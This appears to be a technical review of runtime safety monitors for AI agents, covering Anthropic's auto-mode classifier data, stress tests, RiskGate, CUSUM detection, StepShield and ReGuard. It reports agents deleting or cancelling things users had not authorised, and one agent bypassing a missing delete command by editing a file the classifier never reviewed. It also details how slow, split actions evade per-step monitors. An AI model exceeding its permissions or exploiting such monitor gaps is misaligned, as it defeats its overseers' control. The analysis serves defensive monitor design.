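The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so they may have been less careful than real users. The planted commands were also blatant, which favours the classifier, and Anthropic doesn't report how many harmless commands the classifier blocked in the same sessions. But the gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these differences to explain easily, and the decline within a session fits approval fatigue.

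Users also avoid permission requests by approving whole categories of action in advance. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. According to Anthropic, 5% allowed every shell command, and another 43% allowed interpreters such as Python, which can do almost anything a shell can. At some point, 62% had turned off the checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and 25% of interactive sessions began with checks turned off. Auto mode suspends the broadest of these permissions while it runs.

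A false alarm takes seconds of a user's time and also makes the next alarm less effective. Requiring approval for each command is a category rule with a person as its fallback, and here that fallback had largely stopped working.

Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions that its safety systems had flagged in May and June 2026. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a language model graded the harm.

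### The independent stress test

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result in *Measuring the Permission Gate*. They wrote 128 requests of the kind a software team might make, such as "cancel my stale job for ticket 4812", and ran them in a simulated system where permitted targets sat alongside forbidden ones with similar names. The requests varied in how vague they were, how many items they covered and how much was at stake. They then compared each of the agent's 253 changes with a fixed list of what the user had authorised.

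| Task | Unsafe actions blocked | Safe actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Cancel computing jobs | 15 of 32 | 6 of 57 |
| Delete stored files | 6 of 84 | 1 of 4 |
| Delete code branches | 5 of 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Restart services | 1 of 4 | 13 of 40 |
| All | 27 of 142 | 22 of 111 |

Auto mode missed 81.0% of the unsafe actions and blocked 19.8% of the safe ones. It therefore blocked safe and unsafe actions about equally often, so over the whole test an alarm did not help distinguish them. It did much better on job cancellations, where it blocked 47% of unsafe actions and 11% of safe ones. Auto mode also raised the share of tasks that the agent completed safely from 29.7% to 32.8%.

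Part of the gap between these figures and Anthropic's comes from actions that the classifier never reviewed. When the agent couldn't find the usual command for deleting a stored file, it often edited the project file that listed the stored items. Auto mode allows such edits in its second tier. They made up 93 of the 253 actions, and 51 of them were unsafe. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it still missed 70.3% of the unsafe ones and blocked 31.9% of the safe ones.

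Most of the remaining difference comes from the choice of cases. Anthropic counted false alarms on ordinary work, where few actions come close to a limit. Ji and colleagues deliberately put every request near one, and they don't think their result contradicts Anthropic's. A monitor had to know which jobs belonged to the user to decide correctly, and that information was often in the tool results that the classifier doesn't receive. Anthropic found the same weakness, as most of the misses it examined came from misjudging what the user had authorised.

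The share of alarms that are true also depends on how common unsafe actions are. In this test, 56% of the actions were unsafe, so 55% of the alarms were true. That is far more than the 2% calculated for ordinary work, even though the classifier performed much worse in this test.

The classifier became stricter when more was at stake, but not much more accurate. In tasks on live systems, it missed 74.7% of unsafe actions, down from 88.1%, but blocked 34.8% of safe ones, up from 9.2%. Blocked commands counted again when the agent retried them, which somewhat inflates the false-alarm rate.

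The test used one model, four kinds of task and the version of auto mode current in April 2026. Another language model labelled the actions, and a person who checked 50 of the labels agreed with 44. The results can't be used to estimate error rates in everyday use, but they show that the March figures would be misleading for one kind of request.

### How the costs bear on the four rules

A ban on a category of action blocks every use of it, so it is worthwhile if the share of harmful uses exceeds $c/(c+L)$, where $c$ is the loss from blocking a harmless use and $L$ is the loss from allowing a harmful one. Suppose agents delete folders 1,000 times and one deletion destroys data that has no backup. With $c = 1$ and $L = 500$, a ban prevents a loss of 500 units but causes a loss of 999 by blocking harmless deletions. If a monitor can also detect whether a backup exists, and only 100 of the deletions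 lack one, it can block those alone. This still prevents the loss of 500 units but reduces the loss from false alarms to 99.

Giving a monitor more information can reduce misses without a stricter threshold. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic responded mainly by giving the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. The miss rate on Apollo's attacks fell from 12% to 7%. This supports trajectory rules, although Anthropic doesn't report how the change affected false alarms.

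Bans are still attractive for actions an agent rarely needs, and users of auto mode have added some themselves. Vorwerck describes engineers at the self-driving company Nuro who ban the most dangerous commands, such as one that deletes a folder and everything in it. A manager at Garner Health, a healthcare company, doesn't let auto mode approve messages to other people. Such bans don't cause approval fatigue, because the monitor blocks the action without asking anyone to approve it.

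Acting at the last recoverable point should produce the fewest false alarms. If the model of the system is exact, every action that leaves the viability kernel makes harm certain, so every alarm is true. This also appealed to the pilots, who would not have accepted needless interventions. False alarms return when the designer plans for the worst case. A monitor using a robust kernel would block a purchase because of a one-in-a-million chance of a surcharge, which is far below the cost threshold of 0.2%.

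Counting false alarms overstates the harm done by a monitor that slows an agent as it approaches danger. The count is high because the monitor nearly always intervenes while the agent could still turn back, and many agents would have done so anyway. But each correction is small and, as in the earlier example with 60 units, mainly causes delay, which matters for urgent work but hardly at all for a job that runs overnight.

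Of the four, only a forecast produces the $p$ in the formula, so an operator can set its threshold directly from the costs. This requires accurate estimates of small probabilities, which take far more than ProbGuard's 30 runs per task. It also requires $r$ and $d$, so the operator has to test the forecast together with the intervention it triggers, on the agent they will be used with.

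## Whether a slow approach escapes the monitor

Ignoring small deviations reduces false alarms, but an agent can reach the unsafe set through a long series of them. Each step looks harmless, and nobody has to intend the result. The agent that kept lowering the priority of the emergency services' share of a 5G network is an example. Asking a person to watch for this is unlikely to help much, because people catch fewer dangerous commands the longer a session lasts.

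### Five transfers of $4,800

A gradual approach gets past any rule that checks steps one at a time or limits only their speed. Marín and Chaudhary describe five transfers of $4,800 to the same recipient within half an hour, when a second person has to approve any transfer of $5,000 or more. None of the five needs approval, although they total $24,000.

Here is how three possible rules would treat these transfers, and the same five at a rate of one a week:

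| Rule | Five in half an hour | One a week |
|---|---|---|
| Approval for any transfer of $5,000 or more | Passes all five | Passes all five |
| At most $10,000 an hour | Refuses the third | Passes all five |
| Approval once the total to one recipient reaches $5,000 | Holds the second | Holds the second |

The third rule works at any speed because its state includes the accumulated quantity. The filter that acts at the last recoverable point also works at any speed. If the budget agent starts with 20 units and spends 1 an hour, that filter allows 20 hours of spending and refuses the next, whether the hours are consecutive or months apart. A barrier function also holds against a slow approach, because the amount each step may use shrinks with the margin. A fixed limit on speed does not, because an agent that may contact ten people a day can contact 3,650 in a year.

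Someone still has to decide when the total resets. If it resets with every run, five runs can make one transfer each without needing approval. If it never resets, an agent that pays a supplier $4,800 a month will need approval for every invoice after the first. Counting only the last three weeks would avoid those approvals, but $57,600 a year could then leave the account without anyone approving it. A better solution is for a person to approve the supplier and a yearly amount, and for the monitor to count payments against that amount.

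The total must also count the right thing. For disclosure, that might be the number of different customer records that have left the company, because a message adds one to a count of messages whether it contains one record or a thousand.

### How RiskGate works

RiskGate, which Marín and Chaudhary presented in April 2026, monitors an agent's behaviour for slow changes. It rests on the principle that an agent should act only when its estimated ability to act correctly exceeds an estimate of the risk nobody can observe directly. That risk has three parts: drift in the agent's behaviour, unequal treatment of different groups, and the difference between how an action looks alone and what it means in a sequence.

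RiskGate's state mainly describes the agent's recent behaviour:

$$\theta = \langle p_{\text{tx}},\ p_{\text{tools}},\ \delta_{\text{bias}},\ \sigma_{\text{stab}},\ KL_{\text{tx}},\ KL_{\text{tools}},\ \tau \rangle.$$

The first two entries are how often each outcome occurred in the last 300 transactions and each kind of tool call in the last 200. $\delta_{\text{bias}}$ concerns gaps between customer groups in the share of requests blocked, and $\sigma_{\text{stab}}$ measures how erratic RiskGate's own threshold-setting has become. The two $KL$ entries measure how far current frequencies $p$ have moved from reference frequencies $q$, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

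$$KL = \sum_k p(k) \log_2 \frac{p(k)}{q(k)},$$

which is zero when the two sets of frequencies match. The last entry, $\tau$, stands for the thresholds.

During a run, RiskGate does the following:

1. It calculates a margin for drift, fairness and stability. Each margin is $d = (\text{limit} - \text{current value})/\text{limit}$, so it is 1 with no deviation, 0 at the limit and negative beyond it. For drift, RiskGate uses the smaller of the margins for transactions and tool calls.
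2. It cuts off any margin below −1 and combines the three into a *viability index*,

$$VI = 0.5\,d_{\text{drift}} + 0.3\,d_{\text{fairness}} + 0.2\,d_{\text{stability}}.$$

3. It fits a straight line to the last 50 values of the index. If the line has a negative slope $b$, the forecast number of steps until the index reaches zero is

$$t^* = -\frac{VI}{b}.$$

4. It tightens its thresholds if the index is below 0.3, if $t^*$ is below a chosen value, or if any margin has reached zero.
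5. It stops the agent if a margin is at its limit and the threshold can't go any lower.

A separate component, PlanGovernor, looks for suspicious sequences. It has rules for split transfers, steadily increasing transfers to one recipient, circular transfers, and a change of login details combined with a transfer.

These automatic interventions can only tighten the thresholds. If an attacker could get RiskGate to raise a limit, the margin would grow even though the agent's behaviour was no safer. The drawback is that if the monitor becomes too strict, it can be loosened only by a person or by the slower process through which RiskGate learns its thresholds.

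Tightening the limit also changes the measurement. With a drift of 0.04 and a limit of 0.085, the margin is 0.53. Lowering the limit to 0.06 reduces the margin to 0.33 and the index by about 0.1, even though the agent has done nothing new. Marín and Chaudhary acknowledge that such a drop looks the same as real drift in the fitted line.

### What the average conceals

Suppose the drift margin is −0.1 and the other two are 1. The index is then

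$$0.5 \times (-0.1) + 0.3 \times 1 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.45.$$

The agent has already broken one limit, but the index is well above 0.3, the level at which RiskGate would act on it. If fairness is the only problem, the cut-off at −1 keeps the index at 0.4 or higher, however unequal the treatment becomes. RiskGate also checks each margin separately, which would reveal these breaches, but that check tightens the thresholds only once a margin has reached zero.

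The forecast has the same weakness. Marín and Chaudhary work through an invented case in which an agent handles 500 loan applications and gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. After 300 applications the three margins are 0.960, 0.376 and 0.833, and the index is 0.760. It is falling by 0.000624 per application, so

$$t^* = \frac{0.760}{0.000624} \approx 1{,}219.$$

The fairness margin would reach zero about 181 applications later, a figure found by dividing the margin by its own rate of decline, 0.00208. The forecast based on the index is almost seven times too long. The event it predicts also can't happen if the other margins stay where they are, because the cut-off would stop the index at about 0.35.

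In the paper's example, RiskGate still intervenes at application 300 because the gap between the groups has exceeded a separate target. This limit on the gap itself triggers the intervention, not the index or the forecast.

Marín and Chaudhary prove that, if the decline is linear, $t^*$ is at least as long as the true time until a limit is broken. They call this "conservative", but a cautious estimate for an alarm would err on the short side, because an estimate that is too long makes the alarm late. Their proposal to forecast each margin separately would fix this part of the problem.

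A straight-line forecast also overestimates the time left when an agent approaches a limit at an increasing rate. Suppose the budget agent starts with 100 units, spends 1 in the first hour, and spends 1 more each hour than in the hour before. After five hours it has 85 left and is spending 5 an hour. At that rate the money would last another 17 hours, but because spending keeps rising, the agent overdraws the account nine hours later. RiskGate can test for a curve and calculate a range for $t^*$, but only on request, not as part of the live check.

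The paper also works through the example of the five transfers. The agent has previously made 100 calls, 20 of them transfers. After four more transfers, the drift is 0.00184 against a limit of 0.085, and the index is still about 0.913. The state records how often the agent makes transfers but not how much it sends or to whom, so it doesn't include the running total sent.

In the example, PlanGovernor then blocks the fifth transfer, after $19,200 has left the account. Its rule applies to three or more transfers to one recipient that are each below the approval limit but together reach it. The third transfer already meets these conditions, bringing the total to $14,400. Blocking it would have limited the loss to $9,600.

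These examples show how the equations behave, but RiskGate's detection and false-alarm rates are still unknown.

### Alarms based on the time left

Forecasting each margin separately leaves another difficulty. If a margin $m$ falls by $v$ a step, the time left is $m/v$. An alarm that goes off when 50 steps remain therefore goes off at $m = 50v$:

| Decline per step | Margin at the alarm |
|---|---|
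| 0.01 | 0.5 |
| 0.001 | 0.05 |
| 0.0001 | 0.005 |

An agent that approaches more slowly gets closer before the alarm. This does no harm if the forecast is exact, because 50 steps remain in every case. But an error of 0.05 in the margin would use up all the remaining time in the second, slower case and only a tenth of it in the first. The agent might also speed up. If the margin is 0.05 and starts shrinking by 0.01 a step, five steps remain instead of 50.

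A slow decline is also harder to measure. If readings of the margin have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the slope of a line fitted to 50 of them has a typical error of about 0.001. That error is small compared with a decline of 0.01 but as large as a decline of 0.001, which the monitor could easily mistake for no decline.

Aircraft engineers met this problem in the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which warns pilots about other aircraft and recommends a climb or descent. *Introduction to TCAS II Version 7.1* (2011), a booklet from the US Federal Aviation Administration, explains that TCAS decides when to alert pilots mainly by the time until two aircraft are closest. TCAS estimates this time, called tau, by dividing the distance between the aircraft by their closing speed. When one aircraft slowly overtakes another, they can come very close without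 tau falling below the alert threshold.

The engineers added a minimum distance, DMOD. Kuchar (2006) gives the modified formula, which for distance $r$ and closing speed $c$ is

$$\tau_{\text{mod}} = \frac{r^2 - \text{DMOD}^2}{r\,c},$$

with $\tau_{\text{mod}} = 0$ whenever $r$ is less than DMOD. Between 5,000 and 10,000 feet, TCAS recommends a manoeuvre at 25 seconds, and DMOD is 0.55 nautical miles (about a kilometre). The horizontal test is then met at these distances:

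| Closing speed (knots) | Distance with tau alone (nautical miles) | Distance with DMOD |
|---|---|---|
| 600 | 4.17 | 4.24 |
| 100 | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.62 |

The change makes almost no difference to a fast approach, but at 20 knots the warning comes at more than four times the distance. The vertical test has a similar minimum of 600 feet at these altitudes, and TCAS recommends a manoeuvre only if the aircraft meet both tests. The FAA still describes the same combination of time and distance in slides for a 2024 meeting of the UN's aviation agency.

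Slow encounters also caused repeated alerts about the same aircraft, for example when two planes were approaching parallel runways. The engineers made alerts harder to cancel once they had begun. An agent hovering near a threshold could also cause repeated alerts, and the same remedy would work.

An agent's monitor could raise an alarm when 50 steps remain before the margin reaches zero, or when the margin falls to 0.2. A decline of 0.01 a step would still trigger the alarm at 0.5, but a decline of 0.001 a step would now trigger it at 0.2, with 200 steps left. The 0.2 floor must apply to each margin separately, because a floor on RiskGate's index would leave the averaging problem in place.

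### Adding up weak evidence

Sometimes a monitor has no total to measure, only weak signs that the agent's behavior has changed. Suppose a coding agent normally opens a file outside its project in 5% of its calls, and the operator wants to know if that rate rises to 20%. One such call is weak evidence of a rise, but a run of them is stronger evidence.

The statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum test, or CUSUM, for this kind of problem in 1954. After each observation $x_k$, the monitor updates a score:

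$$C_k = \max\left(0,\ C_{k-1} + \ln \frac{f_1(x_k)}{f_0(x_k)}\right).$$

Here $f_0(x_k)$ is the probability of the observation before the change and $f_1(x_k)$ is its probability afterwards. In the example, a call outside the project adds $\ln(0.20/0.05) = 1.39$ to the score, and any other call subtracts 0.17. The score never goes below zero, so a long period of normal behaviour can't offset the evidence of a later change. The monitor raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold.

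*Quickest Change Detection* (2012), a tutorial, explains that the probability of a false alarm isn't well defined when the time of the change is unknown. Engineers instead use the average time to a false alarm, $\gamma$. Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that CUSUM comes as close as possible to the shortest worst-case delay as $\gamma$ becomes large, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of Lorden's work. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) gives the limit in a simple form:

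$$\text{average delay} \gtrsim \frac{\ln \gamma}{D},$$

where $D$ is the average evidence in each observation after the change, in units called nats.

For about one false alarm in 10,000 steps, the threshold is $\ln 10{,}000 = 9.2$. The alarm then takes about 18 steps if each step carries 0.5 nats of evidence, and about 184 if each carries 0.05. The coding agent's calls carry 0.14 nats each, so the alarm would take about 66 calls.

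When a change is slower, the evidence per step usually shrinks faster than the harm per step, so a slow change can do more total harm before the monitor detects it. Suppose the readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the change shifts their average by $\delta$. Each reading then provides $\delta^2/2$ nats of evidence. A shift of 1 gives 0.5 nats and a shift of 0.32 gives about 0.05, so the smaller shift takes about ten times as long to detect. If harm is proportional to the shift, the smaller shift does about a third as much harm per step, but about three times as much in total. A cap on a running total limits the harm to the same amount at any speed.

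The test also has to be tuned for a change of about the right size. In the same example, a monitor tuned for a shift of 1 subtracts half a unit from every reading. A real shift of 0.32 doesn't make up for this, so the score tends to fall back to zero. It eventually passes the threshold by chance, after roughly 600 steps instead of 184. *Many Steps into One* (2026) cites earlier work that found the delay of a badly matched test can exceed the time between false alarms.

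Finally, the monitor needs a baseline for normal behaviour. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) describes this requirement as impractical for the inputs and outputs of generative AI, and proposes a test that learns from past observations how the data may have shifted. If performance declines from the start, there may be no normal period to learn from. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that performance in long conversations began to decline at the first turn. In one replay, the best detector caught only 6.7% of the changes.

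The same study then removed this background decline and introduced drift on a schedule. A CUSUM rule developed on GPT-4o-mini caught 6 of 18 drifting conversations with Llama 3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. A threshold on another signal caught 11 and 16 respectively, but raised false alarms in 6 and 3 of the 12 conversations without drift. The samples are small, but they give little reason to expect a detector built for one model to work on another.

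### False alarms over a whole run

If a monitor averages 10,000 steps between false alarms, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 2% in a run of 200 steps and 39% in a run of 5,000. *Asymptotic Exponentiality of the Distribution of First Exit Times* shows that the time to a false alarm approximately follows an exponential distribution, so the chance in a run of $n$ steps is about $1 - e^{-n/10{,}000}$.

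An operator may prefer to limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole run, however long it lasts. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, developed a test that does this. It starts with a verifier, a model that scores the run after each action, and compares how likely the scores so far would be in a failing run and in a successful one:

$$M_t = \frac{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{failure})}{p(\text{scores up to step } t \mid \text{success})}.$$

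Across successful runs, this ratio averages 1 at every step. By Ville's inequality, which also gave the bound for barrier functions under random disturbances, the chance that it ever reaches $1/\alpha$ in such a run is at most $\alpha$. If the operator accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs, the monitor can stop a run when the ratio reaches 20. It can check the ratio after every action without raising the false alarm rate above 5%.

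Nobody knows the two probabilities exactly, so Sadhuka and colleagues train a simple classifier at each step to estimate the chance of success. Suppose 80% of runs succeed, but the classifier gives the current run a 10% chance. The ratio is then $(0.9/0.1) \times (0.8/0.2) = 36$, which is above 20. To allow for errors in the classifier, they take a separate set of successful runs and set the actual threshold from the highest ratio each run reached. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and 95% confidence in the guarantee, this takes at least 59 successful runs.

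The monitor reportedly detected failing runs better than simpler methods did on six datasets with three agents. On one dataset, stopping failing runs early preserved up to 90% of the agent's accuracy with 80% of the tokens. But the guarantee covers only false alarms, so a monitor that never raised an alarm would satisfy it. The guarantee also assumes that new runs resemble earlier ones, which may stop being true if the agent or its tasks slowly change.

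A simple test can raise the alarm earlier than a more elaborate one. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026) compared E-valuator with a single threshold on the verifier's score, also set from labelled examples. On mathematics problems, the single threshold flagged wrong answers about halfway through, while E-valuator caught more of them but much later. The single threshold was also earlier on harmful text and conversations.

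The verifier made more difference than the choice of test. The monitors caught nearly all the harmful text in one dataset with a verifier trained for the task, but less than 80% of the harmful conversations in another with a general-purpose verifier. The verifier also matters for detecting a gradual approach, because if its score leaves out the total, no threshold can recover it.

### Measuring whether an alarm comes in time

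Most tests of monitors count how many harmful runs they flag, including those they flag too late. Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues (2026), in *StepShield*, a benchmark from January 2026, also measure the timing. For each harmful run, they mark the first step that breaks the agent's instructions. They then calculate three measures:

- The *early intervention rate* is the share of flagged harmful runs in which the first alarm comes at the marked step or within the next three.
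- The *intervention gap* is the average number of steps from the marked step to the alarm, and is negative if the alarm comes first.
- *Tokens saved* is the share of the text from the marked step onwards that the monitor stops the agent from acting on.

For example, in a run of 20 equal-length steps where the eighth is the marked step, an alarm at the ninth counts as early. The gap is 1, and the monitor saves 12 of 13 steps, or 92% of the tokens.

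The benchmark contains 9,429 runs by coding agents, with an average of 12.7 steps. GPT-4o and Claude 3 wrote them from 127 patterns of incident, such as leaking data or installing a hidden way back into a system. Felicia and colleagues tested four monitors on 108 harmful and 108 clean runs from patterns that they had kept separate:

| Monitor | Harmful runs flagged | Clean runs flagged | Early intervention rate | Intervention gap |
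|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model (GPT-4.1-mini) | 95.4% | 5.6% | 89% | −0.4 |
| 847 text patterns | 86.1% | 77.8% | 23% | −5.0 |
| 23 kinds of constraint | 24.1% | 25.0% | 8% | −5.3 |
| Text patterns, then the model if unsure | 75.9% | 44.4% | 40% | −2.7 |

An alarm at a random step would have an early intervention rate of 24%, so the text patterns flagged many harmful runs but gave no useful information about when the harm began. The language model was much better and saved 91.2% of the tokens in the runs where its alarm wasn't premature.

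Its advantage shrank on a larger set of 1,278 runs, where the model intervened early in 59% of cases and the text patterns in 26%. The model also raised more false alarms there, on 36.4% of clean runs against 18.6% for the text patterns. Felicia and colleagues trust the smaller set more because they had developed the text patterns on the same kinds of incident as those in the larger set. Still, the model's false alarm rate differed so much between the two sets that the 5.6% is a poor guide to the rate elsewhere.

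StepShield concludes that monitors based on text patterns are unsuitable for real-time use. Its test supports this for monitors that halt a run at the first alarm. The test is less fair to a category rule that refuses one action and lets the agent continue, because it counts only the first alarm. A rule that needlessly refused step 2 and then correctly refused the harmful step 7 would be scored as premature, even though it had prevented the harm.

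On the larger set, the language model's early intervention rate fell from 71% for runs of 3 to 8 steps to 47% for runs of 15 to 20. The rate was 52% when the model saw only the current step, 59% when it also saw the previous five, and 55% when it saw the whole history. This supports calculating totals in ordinary software and giving them to the model, rather than relying on it to find them in a long log.

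StepShield also provides little evidence about gradual approaches, because its runs have at most 20 steps and the models were told at which step to turn harmful. The five transfers have no such step, since each is acceptable by itself. StepShield would also give no credit to a monitor such as TRACES, whose score is meant to rise before the harm, for warning before the marked step.

A test of gradual approaches would keep the total harm the same and vary the number of steps, for example by sending $24,000 in one, five or fifty transfers. It would measure how much money left the account before the monitor intervened. A cap on the total should allow about the same loss each time, whereas a monitor that depends on the size or speed of each step should allow more as the steps get smaller.

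## Whether a safe way back exists

An alarm comes in time only if the monitor can still prevent the harm. A monitor that can cut off an agent's money immediately can wait until the agent is about to spend the last unit, but one that has to wake somebody up must act hours earlier.

The last recoverable point therefore depends on the fallback. Let $\beta$ be a fallback, meaning a fixed way of acting from the moment the monitor steps in. It can rescue the states

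$$S_\beta = \{\, x \in K : \text{the run from } x \text{ under } \beta \text{ stays in } K \,\}.$$

If the fallback uses only actions that the viability kernel also allows for, $S_\beta$ lies inside the kernel, and it is often much smaller. A monitor that waits until the edge of the kernel will then act too late for its own fallback. Suppose the budget agent is spending 5 units an hour:

| Fallback | Balance needed when the monitor steps in |
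|---|---|
| The rental company switches the machines off at once | 0 |
| The monitor cuts spending by 1 unit every hour | 10 |
| A person approves the first cut after one hour | 15 |
| A person approves the first cut after eight hours | 50 |
| The monitor halts the agent and leaves the machines running | No balance is enough |

### Halting, asking, warning and substituting

Halting is safe when nothing gets worse while the agent is stopped, for example when it is drafting a report. Halting can do harm partway through other jobs. Suppose an agent is moving 1,000 customer records to a new database table by copying each record and then deleting the original. If the monitor halts it after 600, neither table is complete, and a shop that still reads the old table can't find 600 of its customers. The halt would be harmless if the agent had made the whole move in one transaction, which a database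 either completes or cancels as a unit.

Anthropic compares this to surgery in its constitution for its Claude models. A surgeon with doubts should decline the operation rather than stop halfway through, because an incomplete action can do more harm than either finishing or never starting. Likewise, a monitor should object to a migration at the first record rather than the six-hundredth. If the monitor blocks one action but lets the agent continue, as Claude Code's auto mode does, the agent at least has a chance to clean up.

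The same problem is more severe for machines that move. A car on a motorway doesn't become safe when its driving program stops. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* makes the same point about humanoid robots, which need power to their motors to keep their balance. Cutting the power to a 150-pound robot makes it fall, which may be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop. ISO, the international standards body, is drafting safety requirements for robots that balance this way.

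A halt may also be incomplete. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study, points out that when the model stops, the surrounding program is still running and tool calls have already been issued. The agent may have started other agents, and *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) recommends tracking all such sub-processes so that an overseer can stop them together.

Asking a person is safe if the situation can wait and the person can judge it. An unsent email can wait until morning, but a car approaching an obstacle can't. The designer also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) defines a pause with an optional time limit, after which the agent resumes. If nobody answers within that limit, the action goes ahead as if it had been approved, unless a later check catches it.

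Re-prompting lets the agent keep working. In ProbGuard's household tests, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues found that agents completed far more tasks with re-prompting than with halting at the same threshold, but more runs were unsafe. Re-prompting suits mistakes that are still harmless and that the agent can correct itself. However, the agent may accept the warning without acting on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) describes a web agent whose user changed the starting point of a route partway through a task. In a failed run, the agent could acknowledge the change but leave the old starting point in the form, and so answer for the wrong route. An agent that agrees to cancel a payment could similarly leave it scheduled. After a warning, the monitor should check the state rather than rely on the agent's reply.

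Of these fallbacks, only substituting an action can steer a moving car out of danger. But the monitor is then responsible for what the new action does. If it redirects a change from a live database to a test copy, the live data is safe, but the agent may still tell customers that their orders have changed. The monitor needs a substitute that is safe in the current state and a way to tell the agent what happened.

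### ReGuard

In October 2025, Pandya and colleagues presented ReGuard (short for "recovery guardrail"), which learns when to replace an agent's action and what to replace it with. They built it by training Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning, so it learned from the outcomes of its own trials.

1. The model reads a text description of the situation. In the driving test, this gives the car's position and heading and the distances to obstacles and road edges.
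2. It chooses an action, and a simulator carries the action out.
3. The simulator returns a margin $\ell$, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle or edge. A negative margin means failure.
4. The model learns a value $Q$ for each action $a$ in situation $z$. With $s'$ and $z'$ for the state and description that follow, the training target is

$$Q(z,a) = (1-\gamma)\,\ell(s') + \gamma \min\Big\{\ell(s'),\; \max_{a'} Q(z',a')\Big\}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

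5. In use, ReGuard passes another agent's action if its value is positive. Otherwise, it substitutes an action of its own, guided by the same values.

ReGuard uses a learned form of the safety value function that scores an action together with the best escape that could follow it. Its only inputs are the situation and the proposed action, so the same copy can guard different agents without access to their internals.

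The simulated car travels at a constant 10 metres per second, so it can steer but not brake. Pandya and colleagues first let each system drive by itself, and some runs neither reached the goal nor failed.

| Driver | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Program that sees the true state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| Language model trained to copy that program | 81.9% | 16.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
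| Language model trained on another model's safety judgments | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Using only text, ReGuard came within 8 percentage points of the program with perfect information. It did much better than the model trained on another model's judgments, which suggests that learning from outcomes explains its advantage. The general-purpose models had no training for this task, and newer ones may do better.

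### Why a next-step guard acts too late

Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard as a filter around several Llama agents of different sizes. For comparison, they built a guard modelled on LlamaGuard, a program that classifies content as safe or unsafe. They trained this guard on 200,000 examples to predict whether the next action would cause a failure, and it stopped the run when it predicted one.

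ReGuard gave the highest success rate with every agent. The stop-only guard gave the fewest failures, but only because it could end the simulation before a crash, which isn't possible with a real car. It didn't raise the success rate, because a stopped run never reaches the goal.

Pandya and colleagues paired this guard with a better fallback, the driver that had succeeded in 81.9% of runs when it was in control throughout. Success still didn't improve substantially, because the guard handed over control too late.

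The test's own dimensions explain why. The car covers 5 metres between decisions, its tightest turn has a radius of 12 metres, and each obstacle is a circle with a radius of 10 metres. Treating the turn as a smooth curve, a car heading for the middle of an obstacle must begin turning at a distance from its edge of at least

$$\sqrt{(12+10)^2 - 12^2} - 10 \approx 8.4 \text{ metres}.$$

At 10 metres, the car can still turn away from the obstacle. If it drives straight on, it will be 5 metres away at the next decision. A guard that looks one step ahead allows this because the car won't have hit anything by then. The guard detects the danger at the next decision, when every available turn also ends in a collision. ReGuard's training lowers the value of driving straight on at 10 metres because an escape attempted at the next decision would fail.

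### Where ReGuard's confidence is misplaced

Pandya and colleagues tested ReGuard's warning score by letting each proposed action go ahead and checking whether ReGuard could then keep the car safe. The score correctly gave no warning for 99% of the actions ReGuard could recover from, but it gave a warning for only 56% of those it couldn't (its true-negative rate). ReGuard therefore allowed the other 44%.

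ReGuard's scores agreed closely with those of the program that sees the true state, and it refused only 1% of the actions after which the best driver could have stayed safe. So it had learned roughly where an excellent driver could still recover, but it couldn't drive that well itself. In the notation above, its alarm marked the edge of the kernel, but its steering could recover only from states in the smaller set $S_\beta$. Requiring a value well above zero would make ReGuard intervene earlier, but also more often when it didn't need to. How far above zero to set the threshold would have to be determined by testing ReGuard's own driving.

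The shopping test replaces the obstacle with a deadline. An agent has to bring a cart of up to ten items under a budget of $50, and it can remove at most five items before checkout. With $k$ removals left, the cart is recoverable if

$$\text{total price} - \text{price of the } k \text{ dearest items} \le 50.$$

For example, a cart with items at $40, $35, $20 and $20 costs $115. With two removals left, the agent can bring the total down to $40. If it removes a $20 item first, the lowest total it can then reach is $55. That first removal makes failure certain, even though it looks like progress.

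ReGuard succeeded with seven of the eight starting carts (87.5%), the same as GPT-4o and two more than the model it was built from. The untrained Llama models succeeded with four or five. With so few carts, ReGuard's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 47% to nearly 100%. The result is evidence that the method can work outside driving, but it doesn't establish how well it works there.

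In another test, ReGuard could only advise a driver, played by a second language model. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering action, so ReGuard just had to persuade the driver to take it. Its interventions raised the rate of safe arrivals from 44.9% to 64.2%, and from 26.4% to 41.6% with a driver who listened only to advice that seemed urgent. Advice was therefore an unreliable fallback even when it was correct.

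Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that ReGuard needs a simulator that reliably reports whether an outcome was safe, which many software tasks lack. ReGuard also learns to avoid one fixed kind of failure, so it has to be retrained for a new safety requirement.

### Is stopping always an option?

One reply to all this is that a monitor never needs a clever escape, because it can always stop the agent. Marín and Chaudhary put this argument in mathematical form for RiskGate, their monitor for slow changes in behaviour. If $u$ stands for its current limits, the moves open to RiskGate are

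$$R_A = \{\, u' : u' \le u \,\} \cup \{\text{STOP}\}.$$

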